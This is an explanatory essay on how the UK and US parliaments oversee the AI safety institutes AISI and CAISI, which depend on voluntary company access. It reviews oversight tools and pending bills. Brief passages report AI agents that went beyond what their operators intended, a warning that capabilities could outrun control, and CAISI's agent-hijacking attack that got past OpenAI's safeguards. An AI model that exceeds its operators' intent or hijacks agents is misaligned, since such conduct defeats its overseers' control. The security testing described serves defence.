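# Legislative oversight of AI safety institutes that depend on industry access and expertise

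## What the institutes do, what they need from companies, and how legislatures check public bodies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. A year later, *Our First Year*, an essay by two leaders of the British institute (Ilott and Leung), counted ten such bodies in an international network. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), takes "safety" to mean ways of reducing the risks from AI, and adds that people still disagree about what those risks are, how likely they are and what to do about them.

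Legislative oversight is how elected members find out what a public body does and correct it. Members nearly always know less than the officials they question. AI safety institutes are even harder to oversee because their officials, in turn, know less than the companies whose models they test, and they see those models mostly because the companies let them.

The British and American institutes test and advise, but they do not regulate. Testing means measuring what a model can do. Advising means telling ministers or companies what the measurements imply. Regulating means setting binding rules and acting against those who break them.

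### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British body, AISI, as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the international summit the government hosted at Bletchley Park, and put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI's purpose is to build a scientific understanding of the most advanced systems and their risks, to work with developers on security before release, and to ground policy in independent evidence.

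In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others (Kyle, 2025). Parliament did not have to vote on the change because no act lays down AISI's existence, duties or powers. Ministers created the institute without legislation and can change it the same way.

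They did so again in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the central department that serves the prime minister. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for AI strategy, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation. AISI was still there in December 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

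The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff, and £66 million a year. Ilott and Leung reported tests on 16 models in the first year. The total had passed 30 by April 2026, according to a written answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). An evaluation usually combines several methods. Automated sets of questions give a quick reading of what a model can do. Red-teamers, specialists who play the attacker, probe it in more depth. In uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, researchers measure whether an AI model helps novices or students with a potentially harmful task.

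AISI publishes some of its results in technical reports and gives away Inspect, a testing platform that other governments and some developers use. It also funds outside research. One published finding, which Narayan cited in September 2026, was that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Other results go only to the companies as suggested fixes, or to ministers as briefings. Ilott and Leung said this is because test results often contain sensitive material.

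The Commerce Department set up CAISI, the American centre, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official title has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It remains in the Commerce Department. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

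In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's directives. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This total is not comparable with AISI's, which counts models rather than evaluations. CAISI's work leans towards national security. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI, so the office that examines the companies' models is also meant to manage the government's relationship with them.

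Neither institute can block a model's release. Ilott and Leung said that AISI's tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, concluded that AISI has no statutory power and that British regulators cannot prevent the release of a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. CAISI works under agreements with the companies and hopes to get information and "voluntary product improvements" from them. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the company and other officials, but it cannot make either of them act. Narayan's written answer credits AISI's findings with tangible changes to models before release but gives no example.

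British ministers have defended this division of labour. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The AI minister told the UK Parliament in oral evidence that AISI complements those regulators, and that it talks to the communications regulator Ofcom and understands the models in greater depth before release.

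### Which committee covers AISI

Select committees, the cross-party committees of the UK Parliament, mostly shadow government departments, so when a prime minister reorganises the departments, the committees change too. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, lists such changes going back to 1997. The latest came in September 2026. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), a Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now shadows the BIST department, while the old science committee continues as the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit over only the Government Office for Science.

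AISI falls under neither remit because it is part of the Cabinet Office. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has long examined that department, but it focuses mainly on the civil service and the constitution.

In practice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has taken the lead. On 13 October 2026 it questioned Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). It announced a long-term inquiry the next day (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026) and published a report in November. The report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), still describes the committee's task as examining the BIST department and its associated public bodies. The committee therefore covers AISI on its own initiative, helped by the fact that the AI minister's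 role is partly in BIST. The Science and Technology Committee also remains involved. It took evidence on the break-up of DSIT in September (*Machinery of government changes*, 2026), and its chair continues to write to the minister about AI safety.

A committee working this way depends on goodwill. The business committee's chair complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. AISI was changing departments at the time, which may explain some of the delay. De Zoete appeared five weeks after the letter.

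### What the institutes need from the companies

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, and AISI regularly does. Such a test shows how the product behaves with its safeguards on, after the public has it. Testers can learn something important without the company's help if they break the safeguards, but they cannot easily show that a danger is absent. If a released model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse, and the two cases look much the same from outside. The difference matters because users find ways round refusals, and a thief who copied the model could strip them out.

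Company help removes a good part of that ambiguity. Pre-deployment access lets an institute examine a model while the developer can still make changes. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Institutes are less dependent on company help when a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) are published, since anyone can download them and try to reduce or remove the safeguards. The most capable models usually don't have published weights.

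An institute needs more than the model itself. Testers also want to know how the company trained it, what the company's own tests found, how company staff already use it, and whether the version under test is the one that will go on sale. They need company engineers to answer questions, because an odd result may come from the model or from a fault in the connection to it. AISI says that it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches and that it supports their decisions on safety, both of which require knowing more than the finished product.

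Testers who find a dangerous ability know that it exists, but if they find none, they know only that they did not find one with the time and methods they had. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026), a letter to Narayan, adds that systems which do well in testing can behave differently in real use. The conditions of a test also affect its result. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported AI agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended, and Narayan told Parliament that some of the test environments were misconfigured, some of the tasks were impossible, and some models had been told they were in a simulation. A member of Parliament who sees only the headline result cannot check for such problems.

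This access depends on voluntary agreements, which companies can end. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the newest models under such agreements. A month earlier, AISI had disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but conceded that a country that depends on foreign technology cannot assume these arrangements will last.

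Institutes also depend on industry for expertise, which they can lose gradually as staff resign, whereas a company can withdraw access to a model in an afternoon. Few people can design a serious evaluation of a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies, at salaries that no civil service matches. AISI has recruited senior staff from these companies and from academia. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

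Such people are also hard to keep. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung was giving up full-time work for personal reasons but staying on as an adviser. By 13 October Irving was giving evidence to the business committee as co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, which covers the end of DSIT, quotes a warning by AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Ministers also can't easily get a second opinion elsewhere in government, because many regulators, according to the Royal Statistical Society, lack the specialist skill to evaluate AI systems.

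A remedy for one dependency may not fix the other. A larger budget would help the institutes recruit, but it would not get them access to a model whose owner declines to share it.

### How information thins out on the way to voters

Political scientists describe representative government as a chain of delegation. In a standard account, Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000), voters choose legislators, legislators choose and can remove ministers, ministers direct officials, and each answers to whoever gave them the task. In the United States, voters elect the president separately from Congress and the president appoints the secretary of commerce, but Congress still controls legislation and funding. AI testing adds a link at the end of this chain, between the institute and the company. No one has delegated a public task to the companies, and they owe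 the institute only what they have agreed to.

Information passes back along this chain from company to voter, and some of it is lost at each link. Company staff know how they trained a model and what went wrong, but they pass on only what the agreement covers and what they choose to add. The institute then condenses months of technical work for a minister who is not a specialist. In late November 2026 AISI wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, prefacing this with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". That is a fair way to brief a prime minister, but nobody could reconstruct the evidence from it.

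Burnham then read selected passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. He also asked AISI to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Members could read the rest of the letter only because the prime minister wanted it published.

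More information is lost at the last step in the chain, from legislature to voters. At the October hearing, the business committee heard three panels at hourly intervals, and AISI's director shared the final one with two other officials. The committee's November report spent about two pages on the lack of a legal power to access models. Much of this condensing is harmless, and some is necessary because certain test results would help an attacker. But people further along the chain cannot tell whether something was left out for those reasons or because leaving it out was convenient.

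Economists call it information asymmetry when the party being checked knows more than the party checking it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) worked out the consequences for the used car market, where sellers know about faults that buyers don't. William Niskanen applied a similar idea to government in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), arguing that an agency knows the true cost of its work while the legislature funding it does not, and that the agency can use this advantage to get a larger budget. An AI safety institute is on both sides of such a gap, because it knows more than the legislature and less than the companies.

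Capture is a different fault, in which a public body's decisions shift steadily towards the interests of the industry it deals with. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries actively seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. That theory does not fit the institutes well, because they do not grant licences or set prices. Capture of an institute would probably be harder to notice. Testers might avoid a line of enquiry because it would annoy a company they need, or might come to see a risk much as their former colleagues in industry do. Either could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An institute free of capture can still leave its legislature badly informed, so evidence about one of these faults does not settle whether the other exists.

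### The tools of oversight

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two styles of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrols", legislators inspect an agency's work on their own initiative. With "fire alarms", they step in after people affected by the agency complain. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took less of its time. An AI safety institute draws few such complaints, because outsiders rarely see its tests and the companies that see the results have little reason to object that it was too lenient.

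In Westminster members have these tools:

- Select committees call witnesses, request papers and publish reports, to which the government normally replies within two months. Officials who appear do so on behalf of ministers, who decide what they may disclose.
- Committee chairs write to ministers and publish the correspondence. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient, and set a deadline of two weeks.
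- Any member may put a question to a minister. The answer can be thin: Narayan's reply of April 2026 was to a question about the merits of compulsory independent assessments, and consisted mainly of existing policy and a count of models tested.
- Ministers make written statements to both Houses, such as Narayan's of September 2026. The minister chooses the subject and the moment.
- Parliament votes each department's money. The National Audit Office examines how departments spend it, and the Public Accounts Committee questions the senior official responsible.
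- The Intelligence and Security Committee may see secret material, though its remit centres on the intelligence agencies.
- Parliament can legislate. Only an act could give AISI duties or powers that a minister could not simply take away.

Congress has a different set, and on paper a stronger one:

- Committees hold hearings and can compel testimony and documents by subpoena. The House science committee and the Senate commerce committee have the main responsibility for NIST, and so for CAISI.
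- Federal money takes two steps. Authorisation is a law that permits a programme and sets a ceiling; appropriation is a law that provides the funds. Congress can attach conditions to either.
- A statute can oblige an agency to report to Congress on a given subject by a given date.
- The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits and investigates agencies, often at a committee's request. The Commerce Department also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary.
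- The Senate confirms senior appointees, including the commerce secretary and the director of NIST, and senators can use the occasion to extract commitments.
- Members write letters and ask for briefings, some of them classified. A member of the minority party has little recourse if the agency ignores the request, since the majority controls the subpoenas.

Legislators can also question the companies directly. On 13 October, the business committee heard from critics of the industry, including former employees of the developers, and then from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies mostly sent heads of policy rather than the people who train or test the models.

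### Three arrangements and the questions between them

In both countries, companies currently give access voluntarily, and British ministers and the US secretary of commerce answer for their institutes. Some people defend this arrangement as the best available. Others would write the institute, its access to models and its duty to report into law. The British government announced plans in 2024 to put AISI on a statutory footing, but it still has none. The business committee proposes a third arrangement in its November report, which the Society for Computers and Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would continue to supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a separate regulator would have the power to demand independent verification of developers' safety claims and to delay or prohibit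 a release.

Defenders of these arrangements disagree on six questions: whether depending on companies for access changes what an institute tests and says; whether an institute that recruits from industry can stay independent of it; how much an institute can tell legislators; who should fund the institute; whether legislators can judge what they hear; and whether industry or the executive poses the greater danger to the institute's work.

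## The case for voluntary access, with ministers answering for the institute

British ministers defended the voluntary arrangement until at least the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration wrote a version of it into an executive order in June of that year, and some researchers think institutes do better work when another body handles enforcement. Between them, these supporters argue that companies show a partner things they would withhold from an enforcer, and that this access lets testers find faults while there is still time to fix them. They also argue that a small team of experts can change its methods faster than a legislature can change a statute, and that democratic control already exists because ministers answer to elected members for the institute.

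### Why a company might tell a partner more

AISI and CAISI cannot fine a company or delay its product, so a company risks little by being candid with them. An engineer who admits that a safeguard is weak gives the testers something to look into. The same admission to a regulator could become evidence against the company, so its lawyers would want to approve every answer first. The company would then tend to hand over only what the law required.

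Ministers have put this in terms of reputation. In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, the minister answering for the government said that AISI had early access because developers respected it. Narayan had made a similar argument in February, in oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked him whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. He replied that AISI's access to models before release was unparalleled in the world and he had seen no reason to think a different institutional design would improve it. He promised to keep the question under review.

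The relationship seems to deepen with time. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), its work with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into access to its systems at various stages of development. Anthropic also valued what it got in return, especially the governments' expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying details of their safeguards and tools that the public does not have. A statute could require companies to supply such things, but its drafters would have to know in advance what to ask for.

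### Finding faults in time to fix them

The most detailed public example comes from the United States. CAISI's testers got past the security protections of OpenAI's systems by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time. The testers used OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent to help find the weaknesses. They reported the weaknesses immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research, done in partnership with AISI, with concrete security improvements at both companies.

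In a written answer of March 2026, the British minister Narayan said that AISI had identified many vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release. He did not say how many there were or describe any of them.

Both governments also cite the volume of testing, with more than 40 evaluations by CAISI and more than 30 models tested by AISI. Narayan gave the same figure for AISI in October 2025 and April 2026, so it reveals little about the pace of work. A count of models also measures only how widely an institute works, not what difference it makes.

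These accounts are good evidence that developers often act on what testers tell them. But they come from the companies, institutes and ministers responsible, who have little reason to publicise cases where a developer did nothing. One such case may have come up in the June debate in the House of Lords. A peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister did not dispute the account, but replied that AISI had tested both models, that the government had used the results to advise British companies on their defences, and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. By her account, early testing still had some value because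 it gave other people time to prepare, though less than if it had led to the fault being fixed.

### Small teams and slow statutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes. Araujo and colleagues thought all three had benefited from not being responsible for every aspect of AI, and from having no complex bureaucracy or regulatory powers. An agency that allocates budgets or distributes benefits needs elaborate procedures to ensure fairness and openness. An institute with a few technical functions can do without most of them, which helps it recruit specialists and keep up with a field that changes much faster than most areas of policy. Staying out of regulation also keeps it out of some political fights. Araujo and colleagues offered this as their opinion when the oldest institutes were less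 than a year old.

Narayan's reasons for not legislating were also partly about speed. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI was heading, and that the government regulated better when it could name a particular harm. He gave the example of online safety, where ministers had noticed that some AI chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act and had sought powers in another bill to close the gap. When Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before sale and AI models do not, he answered that AI was more like the internet, a technology with many uses, and that existing regulators could deal with it after release.

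Leaving enforcement to those regulators works only if together they leave no gaps. When Onwurah questioned him, Narayan conceded that he had not seen a single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation and that he could not speak for regulators outside his department.

American defenders also argue that a voluntary scheme gives a hostile government less power to abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that companies could share their most novel models with CAISI a few weeks before release without any new law. It warns that a regulatory choke point would sooner or later become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

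### Ministers as the line of control

The last step of the argument is constitutional. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, and the commerce secretary answers to Congress for CAISI, so elected members can already oversee both bodies with the ordinary tools. Defenders can add that a body with no power to compel anyone needs less elaborate supervision than a regulator. If AISI misjudges a model, its advice is wrong, but nobody loses a licence or pays a fine as a result. Parliament can still legislate if it comes to dislike the arrangement.

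How well this control works depends partly on whether members can find out what the government and the companies have agreed.

### What the published agreements contain

DSIT published memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers in 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) provides for the company and AISI to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is looser, since the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) goes furthest. It provides for AISI to receive "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and information on signs of accelerating AI progress,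 and it runs for 36 months.

None of the three documents sets a period for testing before release, specifies whether AISI sees models with their safeguards removed, or contains a rule on publishing results. Only the DeepMind memorandum addresses confidentiality, and it covers data protection law rather than trade secrets or test findings. The documents also have no terms for withdrawal, but a company hardly needs them, since all three are voluntary and not legally binding.

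Testing takes up a small part of each memorandum. Most of the text covers public services, scientific research, infrastructure and investment, including a possible version of DeepMind's Gemini model built around England's national curriculum. Each document also allows for separate binding agreements, so more exact terms may exist in unpublished contracts.

The American announcements are more specific about testing. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements under which the US institute would receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government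 test AI models*, all five major American developers were then taking part.

On depth of access, CAISI's summary of the May agreements covers the reduced safeguards and the classified testing, but not how long before release the testing begins, what CAISI must keep confidential, whether it may publish its findings, or how a company can withdraw. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports a statement from Microsoft that gives a little more detail. Microsoft said that it would develop shared datasets and workflows for testing with government scientists, and that it had signed a similar agreement with AISI.

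CAISI presents the looseness of its agreements as deliberate, because they have to allow a quick response to new developments. That is a reasonable aim for the testers, but the looseness gives legislators very little basis for judging whether either side has kept its word.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applied the voluntary approach to models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring those capabilities and to design a framework for models above a certain threshold, known as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

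Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. This period ends at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure. The order covers secrecy more fully than any of the published agreements, and it creates no duty to publish the findings or report them to Congress.

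The order also rules out compulsion. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The May 2026 draft had already rejected that idea, though it would have allowed the government up to 90 days. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House justified the voluntary approach by saying that American companies lead the world in AI and that government should be their partner and not stifle them.

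The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and need only consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. An oversight committee that watched only CAISI would miss much of the new system.

Officials finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a point that matters to AISI. Conner called the framework a de facto licensing system, as did the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which described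 it as voluntary in name only. If they are right, the American arrangement is no longer a clear example of what voluntary cooperation can achieve.

### Two doubtful premises

The case depends heavily on the premise that companies share because they trust a partner and would share less with an enforcer. Araujo and colleagues favour institutes without regulatory powers, but they think government status has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse risk stronger enforcement later. If they are right, companies cooperate partly in response to a threat, and ministers weaken their own institute's negotiating position whenever they rule out legislation. Trust has not always been enough, either. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The European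 Union's AI Office both regulates AI and evaluates models, so comparing what developers show it with what they show AISI would be a fairly direct test of the premise. Without that comparison, the claim that a statute would make companies less open is plausible but unproven.

A minister's answers also probably do not amount to democratic control. In October 2025, a member asked what effect compulsory testing would have on risks to the public. Narayan replied by describing the voluntary system and giving the number of models tested. In March 2026, another member asked how AISI received systematic information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure. Narayan answered that close collaboration with industry enabled information-sharing, but named no mechanism. Members can press for better answers, and a determined committee may get them, but even a fully candid minister could not make a company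 keep to a non-binding agreement.

Ministers' language shifted during 2026. In February Narayan saw no reason to change AISI's design, and in June the government was still pointing to sector regulators. By September Narayan accepted that Britain could not assume its access would last, and in November Burnham warned that AI could cause significant harm without new rules. But in December AISI still had no statutory footing, despite earlier promises of a bill, and companies still gave it access by choice. The American order also remained voluntary, although MeriTalk reported that two members of the House of Representatives had introduced a bill on 10 November that would make NSA reviews compulsory.

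## The case for putting the institute, its access and its reports into law

British ministers created AISI and a US commerce secretary created CAISI, and their successors have reshaped both without a vote in either legislature. A government that lost interest in AISI could also close it without a vote. CAISI has a little more protection because Congress appropriates money for it. But Congress had still not formally authorised it in June 2026, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

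Supporters of legislation think this weakens oversight too, because a legislature can hold a body only to duties it has written into law. Members can ask AISI's director any question, but no act obliges AISI to report by a given date or to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. A committee that thinks AISI reports too little can therefore only criticise it. If a statute set these duties, the committee could show that AISI had failed in one, and a court could in principle order AISI to comply.

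Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind most of the American bills, argued for continuity at a hearing in January 2026. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as saying that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should write CAISI into law, but he wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards, while Obernolte stressed its testing of models.

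Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a statute would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to eliminate, and that the stability might help it recruit. It adds that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the law to go further and compel access. His *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called the June order a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

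The Office for Budget Responsibility is a British precedent for putting an existing expert body into law. George Osborne, then chancellor, set it up in May 2010 to produce the official economic forecasts, and Parliament passed an act giving it a legal basis ten months later. The act requires the office to publish forecasts and entitles it to any government information it reasonably needs, so members can tell whether the office and the government are meeting their obligations. The comparison is limited because the office needs information from ministries, which ministers control, whereas AISI needs it from private companies, most of them American.

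### What the American bills would require

On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump's order, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 18 June, Obernolte introduced the counterpart to the draft's section on CAISI, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with sponsors from both parties.

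H.R. 9363 has got the furthest of the bills. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee adopted, would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director would have to evaluate American and foreign models, work on security weaknesses such as jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), support voluntary standards, and track how American models compare with those of foreign adversaries. The bill expressly gives the director no power to regulate.

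Under the bill, the director must set up a process through which companies can agree to classified or unclassified tests, but access would stay voluntary. The bill does more to strengthen the centre's position within government. The director must be included in any multi-agency White House process on AI policy, and may send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The sponsors may want such a clause because the June executive order left out CAISI.

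The director gets no similar right to write to Congress. Instead, the commerce secretary must send a yearly report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee within 90 days of the president's budget. The discussion draft set the same deadline and recipients but required the director to send the report. The change gives a political appointee final control over what the report says.

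The report must cover the centre's budget, its consultations with other agencies, its goals and metrics, gaps in its staffing, international competition, and new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Members would learn much more about the technology than about the testing, because the secretary would not have to disclose how many companies gave access, how long before release the tests began, what the testers found or whether the developers acted on it. The secretary could choose to include some of this under "metrics".

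The Senate has an older bill, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. It would also put a centre in NIST, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The centre would work from information that is public or that companies choose to provide. The director of NIST would report to the two committees each year, but only on the contributions of an advisory consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Each company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only the company and the centre could see it. Read literally, the clause would shut out a congressional committee as well as the public.

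The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI 27 duties, ranging from testing models to listing the occupations that most need training. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would put it in charge of licensing private verifiers. Access to models would stay voluntary here too, but developers would have to tell the centre within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. The centre could also recommend new laws to Congress based on the private verifiers' findings.

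Those safety rules are now in a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors developed as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would shorten the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and send the reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security rather than to CAISI. The largest developers would have to give a licensed private assessor access to their unredacted records, staff and systems. The under secretary could then demand the assessor's full report and the material behind it. Officials would thus gain a legal right to evidence about the models, but they would get much of it through the assessor.

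From January 2028 the under secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly summary of safety incidents, without company names. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report each year on whether the private assessors were independent of the industry. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety plans, and the private assessors would report at least every six months. None of these reviews covers CAISI. The discussion draft gave the GAO other work, including a study of federal AI adoption and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, an audit of how well developers protect their model weights, but neither would check the government's own testers.

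Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, is the only one that would give government testers themselves a right to the models. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about its training, their own safety tests and their release plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. The bill therefore combines testing with something close to regulation, and it bypasses CAISI.

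| Text | Access to models | Reports owed to Congress | Outside review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Voluntary | Yearly, from the NIST director to House Science and Senate Commerce, on the consortium's contributions | GAO study of regulatory barriers, not of the centre | With Senate Commerce since February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Voluntary, with compulsory incident reports | Yearly, from CAISI's director to the same committees, within 90 days of the budget | GAO studies of other subjects | Never introduced whole; split into smaller bills |
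| H.R. 9363 | Voluntary | Yearly, from the commerce secretary, with the same deadline and committees | None | Through House Science in June 2026; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Compulsory for private assessors, whose evidence officials can demand | Yearly incident summary to Congress from January 2028 | Yearly GAO report on the assessors; regular outside audits of developers, not of CAISI | With House Energy and Commerce since July 2026 |
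| American AI Security Act | Compulsory for the NSA before release | None in MeriTalk's account | None in MeriTalk's account | With House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence since November 2026 |

All of these bills will lapse unless they pass both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined bill on the House floor in December.

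### The committee vote of June 2026

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 in late June by 29 votes to none. Congress agrees on little about AI, so the vote suggests that the centre's existence is no longer very controversial.

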